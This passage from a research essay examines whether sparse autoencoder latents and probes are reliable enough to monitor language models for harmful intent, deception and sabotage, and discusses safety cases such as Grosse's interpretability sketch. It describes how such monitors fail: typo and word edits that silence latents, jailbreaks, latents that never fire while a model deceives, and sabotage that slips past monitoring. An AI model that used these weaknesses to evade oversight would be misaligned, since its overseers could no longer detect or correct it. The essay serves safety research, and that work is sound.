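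One result favoured latents. The researchers suspected that a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences contained many wrong labels, and they used three language models to identify them. On the mislabelled sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on the faulty labels, though the two were about equally accurate over the whole dataset. A latent can therefore be useful where the available labels are bad, because SAE training does not use them.

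### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's 2025 study is closer to what a safety monitor does. Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests from users, even disguised ones. They trained on harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to stop a model from refusing. Some of the harmful text also appeared in harmless tasks, such as counting its words. The unfamiliar test set used different sources, jailbreaks and harmless tasks. The jailbreaks were designed to get past the model's refusals, not to change the latents.

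A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B scored an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE latent did much worse and could not fit the training data. Several latents combined were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap between the latents and the probe.

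Part of the problem was that the SAE discarded information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, performance fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A developer who tested the SAE only on familiar prompts would have concluded that it kept everything needed to detect harm.

Smith and colleagues are unsure what else went wrong. The SAE may have failed to learn the concept of harmful intent, or the model may not have such a concept, in which case the probe was combining many others. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in a public exchange with the team that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalise better than ordinary probes. If so, the result is little evidence of how well the SAE divides up the activations. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the study, replied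 that the size of the gap still suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, and that his overall view also rested on other weaknesses, including absorption and low sensitivity. Marks's objection is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a method, but it doesn't help an investigator who wants to detect harmful intent from one latent, since that latent performed badly whatever the reason.

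### Probes have trouble with new data too

Later work shows that DeepMind's nearly perfect probe was not typical. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests in three models. They were 99–100% accurate on data like their training data, but recognised only 0–42% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar collections. The probes had probably learned incidental features of the training texts. DeepMind's training data included jailbreaks and harmless uses of harmful text, which made such shortcuts less useful.

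Typing mistakes can also cause errors. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts, then changed about three characters per message to imitate a hurried user's mistakes, such as hitting a neighbouring key. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless messages, the share of malicious messages detected fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The probe read only one position at the end of the message, and the researchers had placed some of the mistakes close to it. Adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the activation there reduced the drop to 0.6 percentage points.

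A typo mostly affects the activation near it. At the misspelled word itself, the activation turned by 43–56 degrees while its length stayed about the same, which moved it by 73–94% of its own length. Ten tokens later, the effect of a mistyped letter was down to 4.7 degrees, or about 8%. Because the activation changes so much at the misspelled word, a change in a latent there isn't necessarily the encoder's fault. Latents read a few tokens later give a fairer test of the encoder.

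SAEs and linear probes both have difficulty with new combinations of familiar concepts. In an artificial example, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) trained on data in which a first concept appeared with a second, and the second with a third, but the first and third never appeared together. SAEs failed when the first and third did appear together, even when they had been trained with the correct answers. Linear probes also failed on new combinations when there were more concepts than dimensions. Sparse coding, a slower method that searches for the best combination of directions for each input, recovered the concepts. This suggests that some errors come from the SAE's encoder, which computes all the latents in a single step.

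Probes therefore have reliability problems too, but that doesn't make latents any more trustworthy. An investigator with the labelled chats needed to measure a "deception" latent's error rate could also use them to train and test a probe.

### What is left of the worry without an attacker

A strong firing is the most dependable evidence. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed a person five passages, four of which activated the same latent, and asked them to pick out the fifth. Across 56 latents in a small model, the person was right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 78% when the four passages came from the latent's strongest firings. Most latents therefore respond to something people can recognise, especially when they fire strongly. An investigator who has checked a latent's false alarms on similar conversations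 can reasonably rely on a strong firing. Without that check, the label may be wrong, as with the Italy latent, or the latent may be responding to something that happened to accompany the concept in earlier data, as with the full stops.

A latent's silence is much weaker evidence, even if nobody is hiding anything. In the worked example, silence lowered the probability of the concept from 1% to 0.1%. If absorption alone hides 35% of cases, silence lowers it only to about 0.35%. If the latent doesn't respond to the language of the conversation, silence leaves the probability at 1%, which is slightly worse than in the version of the example where people deliberately silenced the latent.

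A latent can also mislead when it is correctly inactive. In DeLeeuw and colleagues' deception game, the latents that were mostly inactive while models lied included ones labelled "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". A lie told in a game is neither of these, so the latents may have worked as described, and it would be a mistake to treat them as general lie detectors.

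Whole lists of active latents contain useful information. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained classifiers to detect lies from the latents of Gemma-2-27B. On most datasets, these classifiers did as well as or slightly worse than classifiers trained on the original activations. Bolik and colleagues found that passages with similar lists often share a subject, such as political conferences.

These results come from a trained classifier and from comparisons between many texts, but an investigator usually reads a single list of latents and treats each label as part of a description. The evidence supporting that practice is poor. Bolik and colleagues compared the list for a category with the lists for its members, and found that the overlap had essentially no relation to how typical people consider each member (people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example). Absorption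 can put a concept on the list under a label that doesn't mention it, and Li and colleagues found that even substituting ordinary synonyms changes much of the list. Nearly all of the concern about using latents this way therefore remains even without an attacker.

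## Whether latents describe the model's own computation

Missed firings, absorption and flips under small edits could all happen because the dictionary divides up activations differently from the model. A dictionary might do this even if it reconstructs activations well and its latents have sensible labels. In that case, latents would turn on and off for reasons that have little to do with the model's computation, and making them more stable would not make them describe that computation more accurately.

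An SAE's latents may not match the model's own computation because we can write the same activation vector as a sum in many ways. The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the direction (1, 0) plus 4 times the direction (0, 1), and it is also 5 times the single direction (0.6, 0.8). SAE training favours the second because it needs one latent instead of two, even if the model's next layer reads the two numbers separately. We can't use reconstruction error to determine which sum matches the model, since it is zero for both.

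### The giraffe latent

A thought experiment shows how much an SAE's latents can differ from the variables a model computes with. Suppose a model draws any animal on request. Its first thirty layers reduce the request to fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its last thirty layers draw the picture from those numbers alone. If we train an SAE on the later layers, using requests for hundreds of animals, it will probably find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", because one latent per animal is a sparser description than fifty traits. With a larger dictionary, it might also find a latent for "fat giraffe".

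The giraffe latent could fire on every giraffe and nothing else, even though the layers that draw the picture have no category for giraffes. Those layers would draw a unicorn if given suitable values for the fifty traits, even if no unicorn had appeared in training. Someone who studied only the animal latents would not expect the model to be able to do this.

A dictionary like this could also be fragile. Suppose that a yak has size 3 and furriness 4, that a bison has size 4 and furriness 3, and that the SAE lets only one latent fire. For (3, 4), the yak latent fires. If a new wording makes the yak a little bigger and less furry, say (3.6, 3.4), the yak latent's input is 4.88 and the bison latent's is 4.92, so the bison latent fires instead. A change of 0.6 in each trait is enough to completely change the list of active latents.

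One objection is that a language model does a huge number of things, and any one text involves only a few of them. A dictionary of limited size has no room for a thousand animal latents for drawing and a thousand more for every other task, so training may produce latents for the fifty traits instead. The giraffe problem is therefore less likely with varied data and a small dictionary, and more likely as dictionaries grow. Several studies offer evidence on whether it affects real dictionaries.

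### Dictionaries for untrained networks

If latents reflect what a model has learned, an SAE should find much worse ones in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on versions with random weights. Some of these versions kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), and others randomised those too. As a control, they also ran the trained models with each token's embedding replaced by a new random vector every time the token appeared.

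A language model then labelled 100 latents from each SAE and used the labels to predict which tokens made each latent fire. In the largest model, labels for the random versions worked about as well as labels for the trained one, while labels for the control performed close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that labelling scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

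Random networks can produce such tidy latents perhaps because language itself is sparse. Most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network may preserve that pattern. Latents from the random networks mostly fired on one token or a few. In the trained models, latents in deeper layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they were more abstract. The random networks showed no such trend.

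The result is therefore a stronger criticism of the labelling score than of the latents. It still matters for the chatbot, because a latent that fires on the word "scam" would get a convincing label and a high score, and even an untrained network could produce such a latent. To show that a "deception" latent reflects something the model learned, an investigator would need to find that it fires on deceptive answers containing none of the words usually associated with deception.

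### Random directions as a baseline

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with artificial data, so they knew which directions the SAEs should recover. They built activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and gave each SAE the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When every direction was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly.

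In a more realistic version of the test, some directions were far more common than others. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them the most common ones. This is discouraging for anyone looking for a rare concept such as deception. But the directions occurred independently, whereas real concepts often occur together, so the percentages probably don't carry over to language models.

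Nobody knows the right directions for real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with ones whose training they restricted. Most comparisons used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. One restricted version kept the decoder's directions at their random starting values. Another kept the encoder's weights at theirs, which fixed in advance the patterns that could make each latent fire. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move, but only within a set angle of its random start.

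| | Variance explained (JumpReLU) | Causal editing score (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The editing score measures whether changing latents can make the model say that Paris is in Japan, for example, without changing its other answers about Paris. The soft-frozen SAE matched the trained one on this score, and its labels scored nearly as well (0.88 against 0.90).

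Training could change the soft-frozen directions substantially, so their results don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones. Each direction could turn until its cosine with its starting point fell to 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given concept, and a turn of 37 degrees can raise that to about 0.6. The fully frozen versions are the better test of random directions, and they did clearly worse in both columns of the table.

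Even the fully frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on one test, with an accuracy of 0.70 for each. In this test, Korznikov and colleagues picked the single latent that best recognised a concept, such as a review's sentiment. With so many latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance, much as a few points in the dead salmon's brain matched the photographs. The researchers fairly describe their work as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. A good score on these tests is weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own units, but the tests don't show that it doesn't.

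### Disagreement between training runs

Some researchers hoped that SAEs would eventually list everything a model represents, which would let us verify, for example, that it never lies. This assumes that there is a single correct list, in which case we would expect repeated training runs to come close to it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training two TopK SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in their random starting weights.

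To compare the dictionaries, they paired each latent in one with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight.

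Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its firing well. The most similar latent in the other run responded to fragments of longer, often foreign, words. Whether a dictionary contains a usable "deception" latent may therefore depend partly on its random initialization.

How much SAEs disagree depends on their design and training. SAEs with ReLU and a penalty on total activity agreed more, and earlier studies of such SAEs on GPT-2, with smaller dictionaries, found more than 90% of latents in common. Bricken and colleagues used this kind of SAE when they found their Arabic-script latent again in a second model. Longer training also increased agreement, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

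Training SAEs on more data makes more of their latents match, up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 5 million, so two SAEs can reconstruct activations about equally well with mostly different latents.

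Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two runs will converge on the same latents as the data grow, provided that training finds the best possible dictionary and that there is only one. If several dictionaries tie for best, two runs may learn different latents however much data they have. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the many places where SAE training can get stuck, which would keep it from finding the best dictionary. Their results can't distinguish this explanation from a tie between several dictionaries.

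On a more charitable interpretation, the dictionary tracks something real, though the choice of individual latents is partly arbitrary. According to a study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which Ghosh and colleagues summarise, the unstable latents add little to the reconstruction and lie in small groups of directions that do recur from run to run. Different runs may therefore be like two people describing the same ship's position with different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west. If so, an investigator would do better to look at the activity of the whole group. The concept overlap ratio would also exaggerate some of the damage from an edit, because a slight turn within a group can replace one latent with another.

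Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations, not a universal list of what a model uses. This lowers the standard that latents have to meet, but it rules out the strongest form of the summary claim. If two equally good dictionaries give different lists of active latents for the chatbot's answer, neither list can be the only correct description of the model's state.

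### Assumptions built into SAE designs

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., NeurIPS 2025) shows that each SAE design is built on an assumption about how the model arranges its concepts. Different designs also disagree because concepts that don't fit a design's assumption are hard or impossible for it to find.

One assumption built into an SAE is what kind of boundary a concept can have. Suppose a model places "cold", "lukewarm" and "hot" along a line at −1, 0 and 1. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on everything beyond some point on the line, so no single latent can fire on lukewarm without also firing on hot or cold. A TopK SAE with k = 1 can have such a latent, because only the latent with the largest input fires. If the "hot" latent's input is x, the "cold" latent's is −x and the "lukewarm" latent's is always 0.5, then "lukewarm" has the largest input at 0 but not at −1 or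 1. The same activations would therefore appear to contain a "lukewarm" concept under the TopK design but not under the other two.

Concepts can also differ in how many dimensions they need. If a model stores the days of the week around a circle, specifying a day takes two numbers. A dictionary that gives each concept one direction has to split the circle among several latents, so a small movement around it could switch one latent off and the next one on. Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs missed concepts when their design ignored either property, and that a new SAE that allowed for both found previously hidden concepts.

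This problem especially affects claims that a model lacks a concept. A "deception" latent may be missing because the model has no such concept, because training didn't find it, or because the dictionary's design made it impossible to find. Studying the same dictionary more closely won't distinguish these explanations, but training a second dictionary with a different design might.

### Neurons as an alternative

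If dictionaries are partly arbitrary, we might prefer units that are already in the model. Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP, made up of neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's value, to the model's running state. Using neurons requires no extra training, leaves no reconstruction error and does not depend on the choice of SAE. Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed too hard to interpret, but several works from 2026 question whether neurons are too hard to interpret.

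Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with SAE latents as building blocks for circuits, which are small sets of units that account for a behaviour. One task was to continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". The researchers kept a set of units C, replaced all the others with their average values, and measured how much the model still preferred the right verb:

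faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the strength of the preference, M is the whole model and ∅ means that no units were kept. If the preference is 4 in the whole model, 3.8 with the chosen units and 0 with none, faithfulness is 0.95. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, which is about as many units as the SAE circuits needed. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Circuits measured there were about 100 times larger.

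Subject-verb agreement is a simple task, and the test sentences followed templates. Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons for intermediate steps in reasoning, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering them. Templeton and colleagues used latents to trace the same sort of multi-step recall in the Kobe Bryant example.

In October 2026, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative values separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The audits are preliminary, and the figures depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. Even so, the 90% estimate is much higher than the result of a 2023 OpenAI project, also started by Cammarata, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

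A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested some of this more formally. When the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations it studied in another Qwen model were switched off, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but many more neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons, compared with 37.9% for the smallest, but this was about twenty times as many neurons. Individual neurons may well be readable, but reading enough of them to describe what a large model is doing would still be a lot of work.

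In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap described a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the name "John" in two unrelated settings. It does so when the text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when the text asks who wrote one of the Gospels. The neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases, but its role looks unclear from its automatically generated label, which describes the texts that activate it and does not mention "John". Most latents are labeled in the same way, so some of them may also have a clearer role than their labels suggest.

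These results weaken the case for needing a dictionary, but they don't show that existing latents are bad evidence. A latent can indicate what a model is thinking without being part of the computation, just as umbrellas are good evidence of rain without causing it. Neurons aren't obviously better detectors either. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a follow-up on safety uses, found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with selected neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. A neuron also responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, so a search could presumably find edits that flip it.

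### Confirming a latent by intervention

The main reply to all these doubts is that researchers can test a latent by changing it. If raising the "deception" latent makes the chatbot lie and lowering it makes the chatbot honest, the latent surely has something to do with deception, regardless of how well a random baseline scores.

There are two common ways to intervene. In an ablation, the researcher removes the latent's contribution from the activation. In steering, the researcher adds the latent's direction at some chosen strength α:

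ablation: h → h − z_j d_j

steering: h → h + α d_j

Here z_j is the latent's value and d_j is its column of the decoder matrix. A successful intervention shows that later layers respond to this direction in a way that fits the label, at least in the prompts and at the strength tested. This is causal evidence, which reading the texts on which a latent fires cannot provide. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) makes the general point that activation evidence alone does not establish that a latent contributes to behaviour.

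Detecting a concept depends on the encoder, but steering doesn't use the encoder, so adding α d_j would have the same effect even if the encoder were scrambled. Steering tests whether the model responds to the direction, while an investigator who reads a latent needs to know whether the encoder activates it when the concept is present. A latent's direction may steer the model reliably even if the encoder sometimes misses the concept, so an inactive latent doesn't show that the concept is absent.

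Ablation comes closer to testing the detector, because z_j comes from the encoder. But *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that chatbots adopt, notes that removing one latent often leaves the behaviour intact, either because other latents carry the same information or because the model recovers it from another token. An ablation that changes nothing therefore doesn't show that the latent is irrelevant. The paper favours steering for this reason, but acknowledges that steering puts the model in states it would not normally reach.

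Steering results can also be erratic. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* cites earlier work in which the effect varied with the wording of the prompt and was sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Lim and colleagues saw a similar reversal: when they turned up their deception latents, half of the secretive answers became open. Successful steering also doesn't show that a dictionary matches the model's own units, since the soft-frozen SAEs edited facts as well as the trained ones did.

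### The coffee latent and the coffin

Steering can appear to confirm a wrong label. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs to repeat some of Templeton and colleagues' experiments, and the basic results held up. A latent in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, although it missed words such as "ristretto" and "crema". Steering it upwards made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

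Another latent, in layer 29, had the label "references to coffee". It fired on both "coffee shop" and "coffin" because it responded to the letters "coff". When the researchers steered it strongly downwards and gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something, the model wrote related words such as "casket" instead of "coffin".

The intervention worked, and it confirmed that the latent promotes words beginning with "coff". But a researcher who believed the label would naturally have tried prompts about drinks, and suppressing "coffee" there would have seemed to support the label. A latent for "Morocco" also responded to "mor" in other words, and one labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences fired on the exposure setting of a camera.

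Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and say the examples are not representative, so we can't tell how common such latents are. The three failures also come from a small model with about 32,000 latents per layer. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to rely on the method for safety. That is a good reason not to trust unchecked labels, but it has less force against a latent that somebody has tested on prompts designed to distinguish its label from other plausible labels, as Ronge and colleagues did with the funeral.

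### Latents that steer but never fire

A latent can also have the right direction and steer the model precisely, yet be useless for detecting its concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026), an audit by an independent researcher, found clear cases in a tiny artificial network that compresses its concepts into eight dimensions. For each of the 22 concepts the network represented well, Bal picked the latent with the closest decoder direction and checked whether that latent fired when the concept was present.

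In a well-trained SAE, all 22 concepts had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.90 with the concept's direction, the usual standard for saying that an SAE has found a concept. Two of these latents had cosines above 0.999 but never fired in 500 inputs that contained their concept, so removing them had no effect. Yet pushing the activation along their directions changed the intended concept 203 and 310 times as much as it changed the other concepts on average.

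The network had stored some concepts as opposites, for example one at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0), and the SAE gave the pair a single latent with direction (1, 0). The latent fires when the first concept is present, because its input is 1, but does not fire when the second is present, because its input is −1. A researcher can still produce the second concept by subtracting the latent's direction. If a model stored frankness and deception this way, a researcher could use the frankness latent to make the model deceive, but that latent would never fire while the model was deceiving. Training the SAE better does not help, because the latent already points exactly along the line the two concepts share.

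The numbers in this study deserve caution. Bal reports in the abstract that up to 77% of the concepts an SAE had apparently found were causally inert. That figure comes from the first run of a deliberately degraded SAE and covers all 22 matched pairs, 17 of them inert, whether or not they met the 0.90 standard. In a more carefully controlled rerun, 18 pairs met the standard, and 3 of those latents never fired. Bal also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 on 83 concepts, with the standard lowered to 0.5. Seven concepts met it, and the latent for one of them never fired. Seven concepts are too few to show much about how common the problem is in language models.

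The toy result does show, though, that a latent can succeed at steering and fail completely at detection, in a setting where the researcher knows every concept exactly. Anyone who cites a steering experiment to support a claim that the chatbot was not deceiving anyone needs separate evidence that the latent fires when the chatbot does deceive.

### Whether fragility adds anything

Fragility is evidence of a mismatched dictionary only if a well-matched one would be less fragile, and there is good reason to doubt that. The interference that Gorton and Lewis describe arises even when we read an activation with the model's own concept directions. In the example with 20 overlapping concepts, taking a dot product with a correct direction gave the false reading of 0.6. Any SAE encoder that computes all its latents in one step is open to the same attack, so its readings could be unreliable even if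 the decomposition were perfect. The success of sparse coding in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* also supports this conclusion.

A mismatched dictionary can also be robust. The latents that Heap and colleagues found in random networks mostly fired on particular tokens. A latent that fires on "coffee" wherever it appears should keep firing after nearly any edit to the rest of the sentence, though it reveals nothing about what the model has learned. The giraffe latent would also be robust if the data contained only giraffes and mice, since no small change in size or furriness could turn one into the other. By contrast, a latent that tracks deception depends on the surrounding text, so an attacker has more words to change. Choosing latents purely for stability could therefore produce a dictionary whose latents only detect keywords.

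So neither problem implies the other. The scores of random baselines and the disagreement between training runs are better evidence about the decomposition than the one-word attacks are, because they test it without relying on how an attacked encoder behaves. They don't weaken the natural-data argument as a defence of latents as indicators, but they show that it can't defend latents as a description of the model, because ordinary questions from customers don't make the dictionary match the model's own variables.

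The attacks add information about particular readings. A study of training runs can show that more than half of a dictionary's latents would not reappear in the next run, but it can't show that someone could turn off the "deception" latent on a given conversation by changing one word. That risk would remain even if researchers found the correct dictionary, as long as they still used today's encoders to read it.

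Researchers could measure how much the two problems overlap by taking the edits that Li and colleagues' search finds for one SAE and applying them to a second SAE trained on the same layer from a different random start. If the matching latents flip in both, the edit has probably changed something in the model's activation that affects both SAEs. If they flip only in the first, the attack is exploiting a quirk of the first SAE's encoder. Researchers could also test whether latents found in both SAEs are harder to flip than those found in only one. If they are, researchers could train several SAEs and rely mainly on the latents that recur. Even those might not be the model's own variables, since two SAEs trained on the animal-drawing model would probably both find the giraffe.

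## What fragility means for safety cases

An investigator who doubts a sparse autoencoder's features can still use them to decide which conversations to read. If the "deception" latent fires on a chat about a refund and the model's answer turns out to be honest, the investigator has wasted a few minutes. A developer who cites the same latent in a safety case needs it to be much more reliable, because its failure to fire is then treated as a reason to deploy the model.

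Engineers have written safety cases since 1965, starting in the British nuclear industry. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a standard definition that requires the argument to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The operating environment sets the range of inputs that the argument has to cover.

### One session or every session

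"This latent fired, so look closer" is a claim about a single session. "No sabotage can happen without this latent firing" is a claim about all of them:

for every input x in D, if the model sabotages on x, the latent fires on x

D is the set of inputs the model could receive in use. The claim is false if D contains even one input, however rare, on which the model commits sabotage and the latent doesn't activate. The natural-data argument can't defend the claim against such an input, because it relies on averages and the claim covers every input. A developer can shrink D by restricting who uses the model and for what, but excluding a problematic input helps only if the developer can prevent it from occurring.

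Searching for the worst case is therefore the right kind of test for a universal claim. The edits that Li and colleagues found are counterexamples to a simpler claim, that a given latent fires whenever its concept is present. They don't refute the claim about sabotage, since no model in that study was sabotaging anything. To refute that claim, somebody would have to find an input on which a model does real harm and no monitored latent fires.

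Hiding sabotage from a monitor is harder than silencing one latent on one headline. If a developer monitors ten relevant latents and an edit has a 90% chance of silencing each, the chance of silencing all ten is only 35%, assuming the latents fail independently. Sabotage may also take many steps, and the latents would have to stay silent at every one. But latents often fail together. The "living room" latent never activated on the French phrase, and a group of latents that fail on the same inputs would be little better than one.

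A developer could instead make the weaker claim that the monitor rarely misses and that rare misses can't add up to a disaster. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes this kind of argument about a training method, not latents. There, the developer has to show that training has roughly reached the equilibrium of a game, that the system then makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, that this fraction won't rise above a limit ε during deployment, and that an error rate of ε can't lead to an unacceptable outcome.

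For latents, most of the difficulty would be in the last two steps. Suppose a latent misses 10% of harmful actions. If a disaster takes three harmful actions in a row and the misses are independent, the chance of missing all three is 0.1%. If one blind spot causes all the misses, the chance is still 10%, as it is when a single action is enough to do the damage. Adversarial fragility threatens the claim about drift, because the error rate can rise once someone chooses inputs that the latent misses.

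### Grosse's interpretability sketch

In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), Roger Grosse of Anthropic worked out what a universal claim about latents might involve. ASL-4 is a level on Anthropic's scale of dangerous capabilities, for models that might enable catastrophic misuse or autonomously replicate or carry out AI research. At that level, a developer may no longer be able to argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm. One sketch relies on interpretability, another on controls that limit the damage a hostile model could do, and a third on evidence that training does not reward deception. Grosse presented all three as hypothetical and wrote that none fully addressed the risk of sabotage.

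In the interpretability sketch, researchers use SAEs or a similar method to find latents of high concern and latents of medium concern. High-concern latents represent things like the intention to carry out a harmful plan, and they should almost never fire in ordinary use. Medium-concern latents are worrying only in some contexts. For example, a latent for lying can fire harmlessly when a user asks the model to play a shady car salesman.

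The developer then monitors both groups during deployment. The central claim is that the model can't sabotage the organisation or undermine its oversight without triggering this monitoring and a detailed analysis of the session. If high-concern latents fire more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

To support the claim, Grosse imagines experiments on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. In this scenario, switching off the latents of concern stops the harmful behaviour in all of them. One team tries to build a model that misbehaves in a particular situation without being caught, while another tries to catch it. Researchers also steer latents related to truth to make the model confident that it is being tested, or that nobody is watching, and check whether its behaviour changes.

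The withdrawal rule requires a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose a company's model handles 10 million conversations a day. A latent that fires by mistake on one conversation in 100,000, the rate of the best invented latent in the earlier examples, would fire wrongly 100 times a day. To keep false firings to five a year, the rate would have to be no higher than about one in 730 million. Counting only very strong firings would reduce false alarms, but the latent would also miss more real cases.

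Outsiders could also exploit the rule. In Li and colleagues' 2025 experiments, targeted attacks switched chosen latents on in more than half of the attempts. Doing this to a latent of high concern could make the company withdraw a harmless model. The attackers in those experiments could inspect the latents, which a customer can't do unless the dictionary is leaked or public. If the developer reads each flagged session and sets aside the ones that look manipulated, a harmless model stays in use, but the decision then depends on the developer's judgement as well as on the latent.

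### Whether ablation shows that a latent is necessary

Critics of the sketch questioned the step from the model organisms to the central claim. If switching off a latent stops the sabotage in every model organism, the latent was necessary for sabotage in those models. A different model might plan sabotage using some other combination of latents, or through a mechanism that doesn't break down into latents. The critics also expected the evidence to weaken as models became more capable and had more ways to cause harm.

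This objection seems right to me as a matter of logic, and the numbers make it worse.

Even if monitoring succeeded on all three hypothetical model organisms in Grosse's sketch, and they were a random sample of the misaligned models that might arise, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level (because 0.37³ is about 0.05). Lowering that limit to 5% would require 59 successes in a row. But model organisms aren't a random sample, since people build them on purpose, and a model that became misaligned during ordinary training might represent its plans differently.

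A successful ablation shows that the latent was active in those sessions, but not that it would still fire if the wording changed.

A more sympathetic reader of the sketch was willing to accept much of it if the latent proved necessary in every case of sabotage across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and if researchers found it without much tuning on those cases. The reader would then be more than 80% confident of catching any particular attempt, which would cut the risk more than fivefold if the developer shut the model down afterwards. But the same reader thought it unlikely that any latent would meet both conditions. Even if one did, an 80% chance of catching an attempt would be valuable protection but would fall far short of showing that no attempt can get through.

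### Latents that should almost never fire

A latent for harmful intentions would be useful because it should hardly ever fire in a well-behaved model, but this also makes it hard to find, since researchers would have few texts to label it from. SAEs also tend to learn only what occurs in their training data, so the dictionary may contain no such latent.

Researchers could look for such a latent outside ordinary use by training the dictionary on the model as it was before safety training, running the model on transcripts of harmful behaviour from another source, or instructing the model to behave badly. The last option conflicts with safety training, because a safe model should refuse to take catastrophic actions even when told to. In each case, the researchers would have to assume that a latent found in artificial conditions also fires when a deployed model sabotages something of its own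 accord.

Grosse agreed that finding such latents is an open problem and may be impossible. He suggested that a combination of latents might work where a single one doesn't, such as an alarm that sounds when a latent for harmful intent is active and latents for attributing the thought to a fictional character are not. He was also open to using circuits instead of individual latents.

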